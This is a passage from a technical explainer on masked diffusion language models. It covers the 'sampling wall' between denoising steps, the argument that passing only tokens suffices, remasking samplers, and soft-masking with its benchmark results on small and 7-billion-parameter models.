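# The sampling wall in masked diffusion language models, and the latent pathways built around it

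## How masked diffusion models write text and what each step discards

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over multiple steps, in any order. Most familiar language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one piece of text at a time, from left to right. At each step of masked diffusion, the network predicts what belongs in every blank, a sampling procedure fills some of them, and the partly filled text goes back into the network. This approach is attractive because it can fill several blanks in one step and use words on both sides of a blank to predict what belongs there.

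For each blank, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, but it passes only one entry or another blank to the next step. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (October 2025), by Jo, Yoon and colleagues, named this loss the sampling wall. Several research groups have built continuous pathways around it that carry blended word vectors, the network's internal state, or a second set of vectors that the model denoises along with the text. It is disputed whether the information these pathways carry is what improves the text, and whether people can still read what passes from one step to the next.

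### Tokens, masks and the denoising network

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Much of this research uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A masked diffusion model adds one more, the mask symbol, which marks a position that has not yet been filled in. The network looks up a vector for each token in the sequence, called the token's embedding (768 numbers in the main models of Jo and colleagues). A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, then mixes these vectors so that the vector at each position depends on the whole sequence. This new vector is the position's hidden state, and a last layer turns it into a probability distribution over the vocabulary.

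Image diffusion models learn by removing random noise from pictures. Text has no obvious counterpart, as the tutorial *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, because adding a little Gaussian noise to a word is not a well-defined operation. Masking takes the place of noise. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, gave the process a simple form on which much later work builds. Write $x$ for the original token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary, and $m$ for the one-hot vector of the mask. Time $t$ runs from 0 (clean text) to 1 (nothing but masks). The noisy token $z_t$ then follows

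$$q(z_t \mid x) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(z_t;\ \alpha_t x + (1-\alpha_t)\, m\big),$$

where Cat means a draw with the given probabilities. The token survives with probability $\alpha_t$ and turns into a mask otherwise, independently at each position. A common choice is the linear schedule $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, under which about 30% of a text is masked at $t = 0.3$.

Generation runs this backwards, from a time $t$ to a slightly earlier time $s$. The network's prediction $x_\theta$ stands in for the unknown original:

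$$p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Cat}(z_s;\ z_t) & \text{if } z_t \neq m,\\[4pt] \mathrm{Cat}\!\left(z_s;\ \dfrac{(1-\alpha_s)\,m + (\alpha_s-\alpha_t)\,x_\theta}{1-\alpha_t}\right) & \text{if } z_t = m. \end{cases}$$

A filled position keeps its token permanently. A masked position stays masked with probability $(1-\alpha_s)/(1-\alpha_t)$, and otherwise takes a token drawn from $x_\theta$ independently of the other positions. Larger models often replace the random choice of positions with a rule based on confidence. Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, fills a fixed number of positions per step, choosing those whose distributions have the lowest entropy, meaning they are the most concentrated (Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues, *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

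To train the network, one masks a text at a random $t$ and scores the predictions at the masked positions. With the linear schedule the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\ z_t^i = m} -\log \big\langle x_\theta^i(z_t),\, x^i \big\rangle\right].$$

The term inside the sum is the cross-entropy at position $i$, which is small when the network gives the right token a high probability. About $tL$ of the $L$ positions are masked at time $t$, so the weight $1/t$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating the loss just because they contribute more terms. (For other schedules the weight is $-\alpha_t'/(1-\alpha_t)$.) The loss doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the training code can produce a masked text for any $t$ without running them. This saves compute, but it also makes it harder to train a model to carry information from one step to the next.

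### Three steps of one sentence

Suppose a model writes a four-token sentence in three steps under the linear schedule. Each position that is still masked is filled with probability 1/3 in step 1, 1/2 in step 2 and 1 in step 3. The table gives the two most likely tokens at each position, with invented probabilities.

| Position | Step 1 (input: four masks) | Step 2 (input: "She" and three masks) | Step 3 (input: "She", two masks, "coffee") |
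|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She 0.46, He 0.41: commits "She" | fixed | fixed |
| 2 | drank 0.38, read 0.33: mask stays | drank 0.41, read 0.34: mask stays | drank 0.83, wanted 0.08: commits "drank" |
| 3 | hot 0.31, old 0.26: mask stays | hot 0.30, old 0.27: mask stays | black 0.52, hot 0.39: commits "black" |
| 4 | tea 0.44, coffee 0.29: mask stays | tea 0.45, coffee 0.30: commits "coffee" | fixed |

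When the model commits a token, it discards the probabilities it computed for that position. "She" and "He" were almost equally likely, and "coffee" was sampled even though "tea" was more likely. Yet the next step receives the plain embeddings of "She" and "coffee", just as it would if each had had a probability of 0.99. Because a committed token never changes in the standard process, keeping the probabilities could only affect how heavily predictions at other positions rely on that token.

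When a position stays masked, the step discards the whole distribution predicted for it. Step 1 has narrowed position 2 down to something like "drank" or "read", but step 2 starts with the same mask embedding there as step 1 did. The model therefore loses information about a token it has yet to choose. Hersche and colleagues address only this loss.

### The sampling wall

Jo and colleagues define the sampling wall as a form of "information collapse", in which distributions over tokens become one-hot vectors after sampling. In their example, which has a vocabulary of two, the network outputs [0.49, 0.51] in one case and [0.20, 0.80] in another. If sampling picks the second token in both cases, the next step receives [0, 1] each time, so its input doesn't distinguish a near-even prediction from a fairly firm one. The example concerns a committed token, but the mask is also a one-hot vector,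 so the definition covers positions that stay masked too.

A committed token can pass at most $\log_2 50{,}258 \approx 15.6$ bits to the next step, because there are 50,258 possible symbols (GPT-2's vocabulary plus the mask). In practice it passes less, since some tokens are much more common than others. A retained mask conveys only that the position is still open, and retained masks are far more frequent than committed tokens. When a network runs at every step to write 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps, it computes around 525,000 distributions for open positions, and 1,024 of them, or roughly one in 500, end in a token. With 128 steps, the share is about one in 65. These counts don't measure whether the discarded numbers were useful, and there is a serious argument that a well-trained model needs only the tokens.

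Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) call the same bottleneck the "Information Island" in *MetaState*, because continuous information stays inside the step that computed it. Their definition is somewhat broader because it counts the whole hidden state as lost. They argue that this state encodes long-range dependencies and the overall structure of the text, as well as guesses about single tokens. In their account, early steps often settle the coarse structure and later steps must reconstruct it from a sparse set of tokens, so an intermediate result can weaken or change. They expect this to hurt most in mathematics and programming, where a partial result has to last through many steps.

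### Idle steps and swinging answers

Jo and colleagues hypothesize that the sampling wall "may underlie" two known oddities of masked diffusion, which they call "inefficiencies." The main evidence for these oddities comes from papers that predate the term "sampling wall."

Some steps are idle, meaning that the model unmasks no tokens and the sequence stays the same. In *Beyond Masked and Unmasked*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated generation in 1,024 steps and found that 37% of the steps were idle. Jo and colleagues later counted idle steps in 512 generated samples and found an average of 4.8 in runs of 256 steps, 69 in runs of 512 steps and 376 in runs of 1,024 steps.

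Chao and colleagues also derived the number. Under the linear schedule with $T$ steps, a given position changes during a given step with probability $1/T$. All $L$ positions stay as they are with probability $(1-1/T)^L$, so the expected number of idle steps is

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^{L} \approx T e^{-L/T}.$$

For 1,024 tokens, this gives about 4.7, 69 and 376 idle steps at the three settings, which matches Jo and colleagues' counts, allowing for sampling error. The formula does not involve the network, because idle steps come from the random choice of which positions to open. A better-informed network would have just as many, so the wall cannot be their cause. But it may explain why these steps are wasted, since the network computes the same output again when given the same sequence and nothing else. Jo and colleagues propose that a carried state would keep changing during steps in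 which the tokens do not.

The wasted computation can also be less than 37%. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a known shortcut, storing the network's last output and reusing it whenever the sequence has not changed. This limits the number of network runs to at most the length of the text. The saving shrinks when a batch holds many texts, because the network can skip a step only if none of them has changed. A decoder that fills at least one position at every step, as Dream-7B's rule does, has no idle steps.

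The other oddity is temporal oscillation, in which a correct answer appears partway through generation and then disappears. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded the network's guess at the full text after every step, including the positions that stayed masked. In one mathematics problem, the guess contained the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but the answer had changed to 2 by the final step, step 64. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct finished with the right answer on 68.5% of the questions, but had produced it at some step on 80.5%.

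The sampling wall explains oscillation better than it explains idle steps. If a position stays masked, the next step does not receive a provisional guess such as "25" made there. Jo and colleagues suggest that oscillation can also arise when the model samples an improbable token, which then distorts the predictions around it. The 12-point gap probably overstates what a better memory could recover, because it is based on the best of 64 guesses. When Wang and colleagues chose the answer by a vote across the guesses from all steps, accuracy rose by only 1.5% on average. They also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that keep the same meaning from step to step. This alone brought an average improvement of 24.7% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without passing anything extra between steps. Some of the oscillation may therefore come from how the model was trained rather than from what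 each step discards.

### How researchers score the text

Neither oddity measures how good the finished text is. The oldest such measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of real text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 23 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 23 equally likely tokens. Researchers can't feasibly compute the exact probability of a text under a masked diffusion model, so they use the training loss to compute an upper bound on perplexity.

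Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but a model can predict well and still write badly. Generative perplexity instead scores text the model has written, using another language model (usually GPT-2 Large) to measure how unlikely each token is. This score can be misleading because repetitive text scores well. Zheng and colleagues found that numerical errors in ordinary 32-bit sampling made masked diffusion models choose likely tokens too often, which reduced the variety of the text and improved the score. They attribute earlier reports that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive models at text generation to this error. Jo and colleagues therefore sample their masked models in 64-bit precision and, alongside generative perplexity, report sentence entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within one sample are.

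Comparing generative perplexity across papers is also risky. For an ordinary masked model trained on the same web text and run for 1,024 steps, Jo and colleagues report 108.94 and Hersche and colleagues report 50.46, presumably because they used different sampling settings.

MAUVE provides a check on generative perplexity by comparing the distribution of generated texts with that of human texts. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the results that Hersche and colleagues tabulate, an autoregressive model has a generative perplexity of 12.1 and human text has 14.8, so lower perplexity cannot always mean better writing. The autoregressive model's MAUVE score is 0.760, compared with 1.0 for human text and 0.034 for the ordinary masked model with its full 1,024 steps.

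Scores like these depend on the step budget, the number of denoising steps divided by the maximum length of the text. A budget of 1/8 on 1,024 tokens means 128 steps, with about eight tokens committed in each. Smaller budgets make generation faster, but the model must draw more tokens independently in each step.

### Self-conditioning and two-pass training

The pathways past the wall borrow from self-conditioning, an older technique from *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022). *Analog Bits* represented discrete data as bits, treated the bits as real numbers and ran ordinary continuous diffusion on them. With self-conditioning, the network receives its previous estimate of the clean data alongside the current noisy input. This needs no additional runs of the network during generation, because the previous step has already computed the estimate.

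Training is more awkward because an example masked at a random time has no previous step to supply an estimate. Two-pass training creates one by running the network twice on the same masked text. The first run receives zeros as the carried input, the second receives the first run's output, and only the second enters the loss. Gradients, the signals used to adjust the network, do not flow back into the first run. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that otherwise training could lower the loss by shaping the first output to help the second run, even if that made it a less faithful estimate of the text. Some training examples skip the extra run and leave the carried input at zero, so that the network can also handle the opening step, when there is nothing to carry. In Chen, Zhang and Hinton's setup, half of the examples do this, according to *Denoising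 Hierarchical Representations* (2026).

Training only approximates generation, where the carried estimate comes from an earlier, noisier step. In training, both runs use the same time $t$, a mismatch noted in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026). The same paper points out that self-conditioning adds no new evidence about the text, because the added input is a deterministic function of quantities the denoiser already has.

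## The case for passing only tokens from step to step

In the standard theory of masked diffusion, the discarded distributions add no information about the text beyond what the current sequence already provides, so a perfect denoiser could ignore them. The proof is short, and most of the dispute is about how closely real models meet its assumptions.

### The Markov argument

A clean text $x$ loses some of its tokens to become $z_s$, and $z_s$ loses more to become the noisier $z_t$, with $s < t$. Any token visible in $z_s$ survives in $z_t$ with probability $\alpha_t/\alpha_s$, whatever lies under the existing masks. So $z_t$ depends on $x$ only through $z_s$, which is the Markov property: $q(z_t \mid z_s, x) = q(z_t \mid z_s)$. Bayes' rule then gives

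$$p(x \mid z_s, z_t) = \frac{p(x \mid z_s)\, q(z_t \mid z_s, x)}{q(z_t \mid z_s)} = p(x \mid z_s).$$

Generation visits the two sequences in the opposite order, so $z_t$ is the older one and $z_s$ is the current one. Once $z_s$ is known, $z_t$ adds no information about the text $x$, because every token visible in $z_t$ is still visible in $z_s$. The same is true of all earlier sequences and of any vector $h$ that the network computed from these older sequences, so $I(x; h \mid z_s) = 0$.

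Training aims at this same target, since the loss is lowest when the model predicts the probability of each hidden token given the visible ones, as *The data geometry of masking diffusion* (2026) explains. *Discrete Flow Matching* (2024) proves that this probability doesn't depend on the time $t$ either. According to *Accelerating Discrete Diffusion Models with Parallel-In-Time Sampling* (2026), this is because masking treats all hidden values identically.

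In the "She drank black coffee" example, step 1 gave "drank" a probability of 0.38 with nothing visible. Step 3 gave it 0.83 with "She" and "coffee" visible, so the earlier probability adds no information. It is harder to accept that this also holds for committed tokens. A perfect denoiser should treat the near-even and the fairly firm prediction in Jo and colleagues' example alike, because once a token is part of the text, its earlier probability doesn't affect which words fit around it.

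The wall therefore discards computation but no evidence. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' complaint that the next step must "reconstruct" the lost context from the tokens, which is repeated work.

### Where the premises give way

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, replaced the network's predictions with exact probabilities. They counted how often each of 4,096 tokens follows each other token in a collection of web text, and treated the resulting Markov chain as the true language. This language is simple enough that they could compute the exact probabilities at every masked position. They then generated sequences of 1,024 tokens in 8 to 1,024 steps. As the number of steps approached 1,024, the standard sampler's token-to-token statistics converged on those of the true language, even though only tokens passed between steps.

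LLaDA's sampler, which keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, did not converge, and its output became repetitive and formulaic. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the sampler being closely tied to the confidence scores of the learned network it was designed for.

Confidence-based unmasking departs from the random masking in the proof, but how much this matters depends on the rule. Dream-7B's entropy rule depends only on the visible tokens, so its choice of positions gives no new information about the hidden ones, though it can still produce mask patterns that were rare in training. A rule that samples a token first and keeps it only if its probability is high is worse because it keeps likely tokens too often.

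A more serious problem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute $p(x \mid z_s)$ in one pass, even though that probability is well defined. If filling a Sudoku cell takes a longer chain of deductions than the layers allow, a network that starts from its previous partial result might get further than one that starts again from the tokens. *The data geometry of masking diffusion* counts the learned denoiser's inaccuracy as a separate term in the error bound. A carried state could reduce this term, but in two-pass training it can do so only by adding computation.

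The proof also assumes that the visible tokens are correct. *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling from an imperfect model produces sequences unlike the training data, and that the standard process can't correct them afterwards. A token's old probability is then useful, because a low value is a sign that the token may be wrong.

Yu and colleagues measured how much wrong tokens reduce a model's accuracy. They masked 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and replaced half of the remaining ones with random tokens. LLaDA-8B-Instruct then predicted only about 12% of the masked tokens correctly, while models trained on noisy contexts predicted 23–30%. One of these, XDLM, was trained on ordinary random-token corruption, so a model can gain this robustness without any continuous input. But when half the tokens in a text were random, XDLM left only 45.7% of the correct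 ones unchanged, while the model that Yu and colleagues trained on continuous noise left 98.1% unchanged.

The Markov argument fails if the sampler can erase tokens. An older sequence may then show a token that is masked in the current one, so it can contain evidence that the current one lacks. The value of that evidence is less clear, because the sampler may have erased the token because it looked wrong.

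### Two words at once

Tang and colleagues' perfect denoiser still made substantial errors when it had few steps. These errors arise because the sampler fills several positions in one step and draws each token independently of the others. The sampling wall can't be responsible, since a perfect denoiser loses nothing because of it.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) gives a two-word example. A prompt says that the answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and leaves two masks. If the two answers are equally likely, the correct distribution is half "Harry" and half "Star" for the first position, and half "Potter" and half "Wars" for the second. Sampling each position independently from these correct distributions produces "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter" half the time.

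Now suppose the model fills neither position and carries both distributions, in full, to the next step. No new token has appeared, so the correct distributions are still half and half, and a perfect denoiser returns them unchanged. If it then fills both positions, half of the answers are still wrong. Carrying a hidden state instead makes no difference, as long as the network computes it deterministically from what came before. (A vector with randomness of its own is another matter, because both positions could take their cue from the same coin toss.)

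A carried state can reduce mismatches by making the predictions favor one answer. If "Harry" and "Potter" each have a probability of 0.9, the share of mismatched answers falls from 50% to 18%, but "Star Wars" appears in 1% of answers when it should appear in half. Kawamura and colleagues observed a similar shift when they fed blended embeddings back into models that had not trained on them: "Harry Potter" replaced "Harry Wars" as the most likely output, although the words were still drawn independently.

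Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, worked out the smallest error that any such model can achieve. If $Y$ is the set of tokens filled in one step and $X$ is everything known beforehand, the error is at least the conditional total correlation,

$$\mathcal{C}(Y \mid X) = \sum_{y_i \in Y} H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H$ is entropy. In the film example each word has one bit of entropy and the pair together also has one bit, so the minimum error is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. Over several steps the minimum is the sum of these terms, and it reaches zero when the model fills one token at a time. A deterministic carried state leaves the bound where it is, since the state is a function of things already in $X$.

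The size of the problem depends on the task. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero, so an ideal model can do it in one step. When it shuffles a list, though, it can't use any item twice. Kang and colleagues' formulas imply that an ideal model shuffling ten items produces a valid result about 25% of the time if it fills two positions per step, and about 0.04% of the time if it fills all ten at once.

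### Repairs that pass only tokens

The obvious fix is to fill fewer positions per step, but this slows generation. *DAPD* (2026) is more selective. It uses the model's attention to estimate which masked positions depend on each other, then fills a group with no direct links between them. Positions in the group can still depend on each other indirectly, which *DAPD* allows because a stricter rule would leave too few positions to fill at once.

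Another approach is to let the model take tokens back. In the remasking sampler ReMDM, which Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, a visible token returns to a mask with probability $\sigma_t$ at each step:

$$q_\sigma(z_s \mid z_t, x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Cat}\big(z_s;\ (1-\sigma_t)\,x + \sigma_t\, m\big) & \text{if } z_t \neq m,\\[4pt] \mathrm{Cat}\!\left(z_s;\ \dfrac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma_t)\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,x + \dfrac{1-\alpha_s-\sigma_t\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,m\right) & \text{if } z_t = m. \end{cases}$$

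Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ recovers the standard process. For larger values, the second line fills masks faster to make up for the tokens lost in the first, so the expected share of masks at each time stays the same. ReMDM can therefore use an existing network without retraining. In an example from Wang, Schiff and colleagues, a text could begin with "They sell" or "She sells", and independent sampling produces "She sell". If the sampler remasks "sell", the network can condition on "She" at the next step and write "sells".

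Hersche and colleagues ran ReMDM on an ordinary masked model with 169 million parameters, as a baseline for soft-masking. The two methods can be combined. At the full step budget, ReMDM alone raised MAUVE from 0.034 to 0.411.

| Step budget | MAUVE, standard | MAUVE, ReMDM | Generative perplexity, standard | Generative perplexity, ReMDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 60.02 | 42.53 |
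| 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.199 | 54.95 | 31.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.036 | 0.292 | 52.36 | 21.75 |
| 1/1 | 0.034 | 0.411 | 50.46 | 28.62 |

Wang, Schiff and colleagues had found much the same in their own test, where the score rose from 0.042 to 0.403. Both figures include nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens, so nucleus sampling can't explain the difference. With 4,096 steps, ReMDM reached 0.656, while the standard sampler remained at 0.035. Much of the ordinary model's poor score therefore comes from its inability to revise, and any carried state should have to beat this stronger baseline.

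However, Tang and colleagues found that MAUVE scores hardly changed with errors in token-to-token statistics. They also found that the "loop" version of ReMDM, which repeatedly remasks and refills a nearly finished text, made more of these errors than a confidence-based version. Gains on larger models have been smaller. Wang, Schiff and colleagues report an increase from 45.2% to 46.1% on Countdown with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues tried ReMDM on the same model for summarization and found that it helped with few steps, but with more steps the summaries still ended too early.

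The confidence-based version also falls between the two camps. It stores the probability each token had when the model chose it, and remasks the less probable tokens more often. That probability is part of the information the sampling wall discards. Here the sampler uses it, but the network never receives it.

### The workspace inside a single step

A model that passes only tokens from step to step can still do a good deal of provisional reasoning within a step. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) studies the masked positions that the network predicts but does not yet fill, which it calls latent tokens. Because every position can attend to every other, the hidden states at these positions contribute to the prediction at the position being filled.

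To test whether attention between masked positions matters, He and colleagues trained a second model in which a masked position could attend to visible tokens and itself, but not to other masks. Both models filled one token per step, so neither sampled several tokens independently. When the models filled the position with the highest confidence first, the restriction lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku, from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles and from 27.3% to 18.4% on Countdown. The restricted model also processed fewer tokens, 52–60% as many as the unrestricted one.

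He and colleagues also varied the number of latent tokens in a single trained language model. Adding more lowered generative perplexity from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.48 for a standard masked model. They also used 36-by-36 Sudoku boards to test whether the extra positions merely provide room to compute. A left-to-right model trained to predict the tokens at masked positions improved as it received more of those positions, while one trained to predict only the next token got worse. The benefit seems to come from working out what the other tokens might be.

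This result supports both sides. It means that a token-only model can weigh many unknown words together before committing to one, and does so afresh at every step. But it also means that the hidden states discarded at the end of each step were useful during that step. He and colleagues' ablation removes the workspace entirely, so it doesn't measure how much a model would gain by keeping the workspace for the next step.

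### Cheaper training and a readable record

Token-only models are also simpler to train because they don't need two-pass training. When Hersche and colleagues trained both kinds of model for a million updates, the soft-masked one took roughly twice as long.

The ordinary loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, because training can draw masked sequences from the exact distribution the theory specifies. ReMDM keeps a looser bound of the same kind. With soft-masking, the input depends on the network's own earlier predictions, and Hersche and colleagues note that the input's exact distribution becomes intractable. They train on an approximation, so it is less certain how well the loss reflects the procedure that generates the text.

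Finally, everything that passes between steps is text. Anyone who saves the partly filled sequence after each step has the complete input to the next one, and can read it, edit it or restart generation from it. The latent tokens' hidden states don't appear in this record, but they can influence later steps only through the tokens the model commits.

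## Soft-masking: passing the leading guesses for undecided positions

The simplest way to carry information past the sampling wall is to keep the model's best guesses for the positions it leaves undecided. Hersche and colleagues at IBM Research and ETH Zurich proposed this in October 2025. Their method, soft-masking, mixes the mask embedding at each undecided position with the embeddings of the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability there in the previous step.

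### How the blend works

Let $p$ be the distribution that the previous step predicted at a position, $v_i$ the embedding of token $i$ and $m$ (in this section) the embedding of the mask. If the position is still masked, its next input is

$$\tilde{e} = (1-\lambda)\, m + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k(p)} \pi_i\, v_i, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top-}k(p)} p_j}.$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most likely tokens, and the weights $\pi_i$ are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A position that already holds a token keeps its ordinary embedding.

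Suppose $k = 3$ and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.50, "coffee" 0.25 and "milk" 0.15, with the last 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing the top three probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives weights of 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. If $\lambda = 0.3$, the mask keeps a weight of 0.70, while "tea" gets 0.167, "coffee" 0.083 and "milk" 0.05. The network receives only the weighted sum of these embeddings, a single vector the same size as any other embedding, so its architecture doesn't have to change.

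The mixing weight $\lambda$ depends on how certain the prediction was:

$$\lambda = \omega_s \cdot \sigma\big(\omega_a(-H(p) - \omega_b)\big),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the whole distribution and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The three scalars $\omega_s$, $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$ set the ceiling, the steepness and the midpoint of the curve. They are the only parameters that soft-masking adds, and the model learns them during training. Hersche and colleagues start with a steepness of about 6.7 and a midpoint at an entropy of 0.75. With a ceiling of 1, this curve would give $\lambda = 0.99$ to a fully certain prediction, 0.5 at the midpoint and less than 0.01 at an entropy of 1.5. In practice the ceiling starts near zero, so the model uses the blend only if training pushes it up.

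When $\lambda = 0$, soft-masking reduces to ordinary masked diffusion. When $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 1$, the network receives its own top guess at every open position as if it were a real token, although the sampler still treats the position as open and the guess can change at the next step. Hersche and colleagues compare this to uniform diffusion, which corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks, so the network's input is always a full sequence of tokens, some of them wrong. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keep part of the mask in the input. The researchers suggest that this helps because a pretrained model has learned to predict tokens at masked positions and may have no other way to identify the open positions.

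### Learning to use the blend

Soft-masking uses the two-pass training described earlier. The first pass supplies the distributions for the blends, and the loss from the second pass updates both the network and the three scalars.

Hersche and colleagues got the best perplexity in the smaller model by using soft-masking in 80% of training examples and plain masks in the rest. Using soft-masking in every example made the perplexity worse.

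They also tested whether blocking gradients in the first pass makes the model worse. Choosing the top $k$ tokens isn't differentiable, so they replaced it with a weighted average over the whole vocabulary and let gradients flow through both passes. Perplexity didn't improve, and training took more compute.

### Results on a small model

The main test used a model with 169 million parameters, trained from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with $k = 3$. The extra pass roughly doubles the compute per update, so Hersche and colleagues compared the models both at equal updates, with each trained for a million, and at equal compute, with the soft-masked model stopped after half a million. Generation takes one network pass per step in either case. The table gives MAUVE scores for texts of 1,024 tokens and includes the remasking sampler ReMDM as the stronger token-only baseline.

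| Model | 1/8 budget | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary masks with ReMDM | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.292 | 0.411 |
| Soft-masking, equal compute | 0.143 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.596 |
| Soft-masking, equal updates | 0.155 | 0.383 | 0.535 | 0.602 |
| Soft-masking with ReMDM, equal compute | 0.316 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.766 |

Soft-masking beat ReMDM at every budget, and halving its training made little difference. The two methods also work well together. With a million updates, the combination reached 0.774 at the full budget, slightly above the 0.760 of an autoregressive model with the same backbone.

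Generative perplexity also fell, from 50.46 to 23.53 at the full budget and equal updates. The texts became slightly less varied, with entropy dropping from 5.450 to 5.357 (human text has 5.44). With ReMDM at half the budget, generative perplexity fell to 10.85, well below the 14.8 of human text, but entropy was only 5.217 and MAUVE was lower than at a quarter of the budget. Hersche and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity and suggest that ReMDM's settings need retuning for soft-masked models.

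On held-out text, soft-masking improved perplexity from 23.21 to 21.47 at equal updates and to 22.36 at equal compute. These figures are weaker evidence than the MAUVE scores that carrying information between steps helps. Hersche and colleagues computed perplexity by running the soft-masked network twice on the same masked text, so the improvement shows that a second pass helps, but nothing was carried over from an earlier step. The MAUVE scores come from actual generation, in which each step receives the previous step's predictions.

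An existing model can also learn soft-masking. Hersche and colleagues trained a released checkpoint for another 100,000 updates with five random seeds. Perplexity fell from 23.14 to 21.63, against 22.88 for a control that continued with ordinary masks. The ceiling $\omega_s$ rose from near zero to nearly 1. Generation improved less than in the model trained from scratch, with a MAUVE score of 0.211 at the full budget compared with 0.038 for the control. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.145, so results varied widely between runs.

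Soft-masking slowed generation by 12.5%, from 19.78 to 22.26 seconds for 1,024 steps. Most of the extra time went into finding the top three tokens. The sampler skipped the network when its input had not changed, and ran it 651 times with soft-masking and 636 times without. Hersche and colleagues suspect that the blends change more often than plain masks do, but choosing positions at random would by itself give about 648 steps that fill at least one position, give or take 10, so the difference may be chance. Jo and colleagues hoped that a carried state would keep refining guesses during idle steps, but the count suggests that this sampler did not use them that way.

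### Code and mathematics with larger models

Hersche and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Dream-7B and Dream-Coder-7B, by training small adapters rather than updating all the weights. For each model, they also fine-tuned a control on the same data with ordinary masks. The table shows Dream-7B's accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and on versions with stricter tests, marked with a plus. Each cell lists the control first and soft-masking second, averaged over five seeds, with $k = 1$.

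| Benchmark | 1/4 budget | 1/2 | 1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 19.0% → 24.8% | 33.0% → 38.3% | 59.5% → 57.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 15.9% → 23.0% | 29.5% → 33.8% | 53.0% → 50.0% |
| MBPP | 27.0% → 32.3% | 43.1% → 48.4% | 58.3% → 56.4% |
| MBPP+ | 29.2% → 36.7% | 39.6% → 54.7% | 62.8% → 61.9% |

Soft-masking helped at the two smaller budgets and hurt at the full one, where the model fills one token per step. The drop on HumanEval is within the variation between seeds, but the drop on HumanEval+ is not. Dream-Coder-7B instead gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points at the full budget and up to 7.3 points at a quarter of it.

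The largest gain, 15.1 points on MBPP+ at half the budget, is partly due to a weak control. Fine-tuning with ordinary masks had lowered that score from 45.8% to 39.6%, so soft-masking beats the original model by 8.9 points. Fast generation is still much worse than slow generation, even with soft-masking. At a quarter of the budget, soft-masking recovers about 6 of the 40 points that Dream-7B loses on HumanEval by taking fewer steps.

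In mathematics, Dream-7B gained 2.8 points on GSM8K at a quarter of the budget and 1.1 at the full budget. On the harder MATH-500, it gained 2.5 points at the smaller budgets and lost 1.3 at the full budget.

In the small model, by contrast, MAUVE rose most at the full budget. The code results may be because guesses at neighboring positions can influence each other before the model commits, which matters most when it fills several positions at once. This would be the same shift toward one answer that Kawamura and colleagues saw in the "Harry Potter" example. This explanation doesn't account for Dream-7B getting worse with one token per step.

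Soft-masking Dream-7B also seems to require very little of the distribution. Averaged over two coding and two mathematics benchmarks and all three budgets, accuracy was 48.5% with $k = 1$, 48.7% with $k = 3$ and 47.9% with $k = 10$, compared with 46.5% for the control. These averages are from one seed, so the differences between values of $k$ mean little. But if $k = 1$ does about as well as $k = 3$, most of the gain comes from passing the top guess and a measure of confidence rather than the alternatives.

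The Dream models learned a much lower ceiling $\omega_s$ than the small model. Hersche and colleagues think this is because the small model receives the time $t$ as an input and the Dream models don't. Without $t$, the mask embedding is the main sign of which positions are open and how far generation has progressed, so blending too much of it away would remove information the network needs.

### Straight lines and spheres

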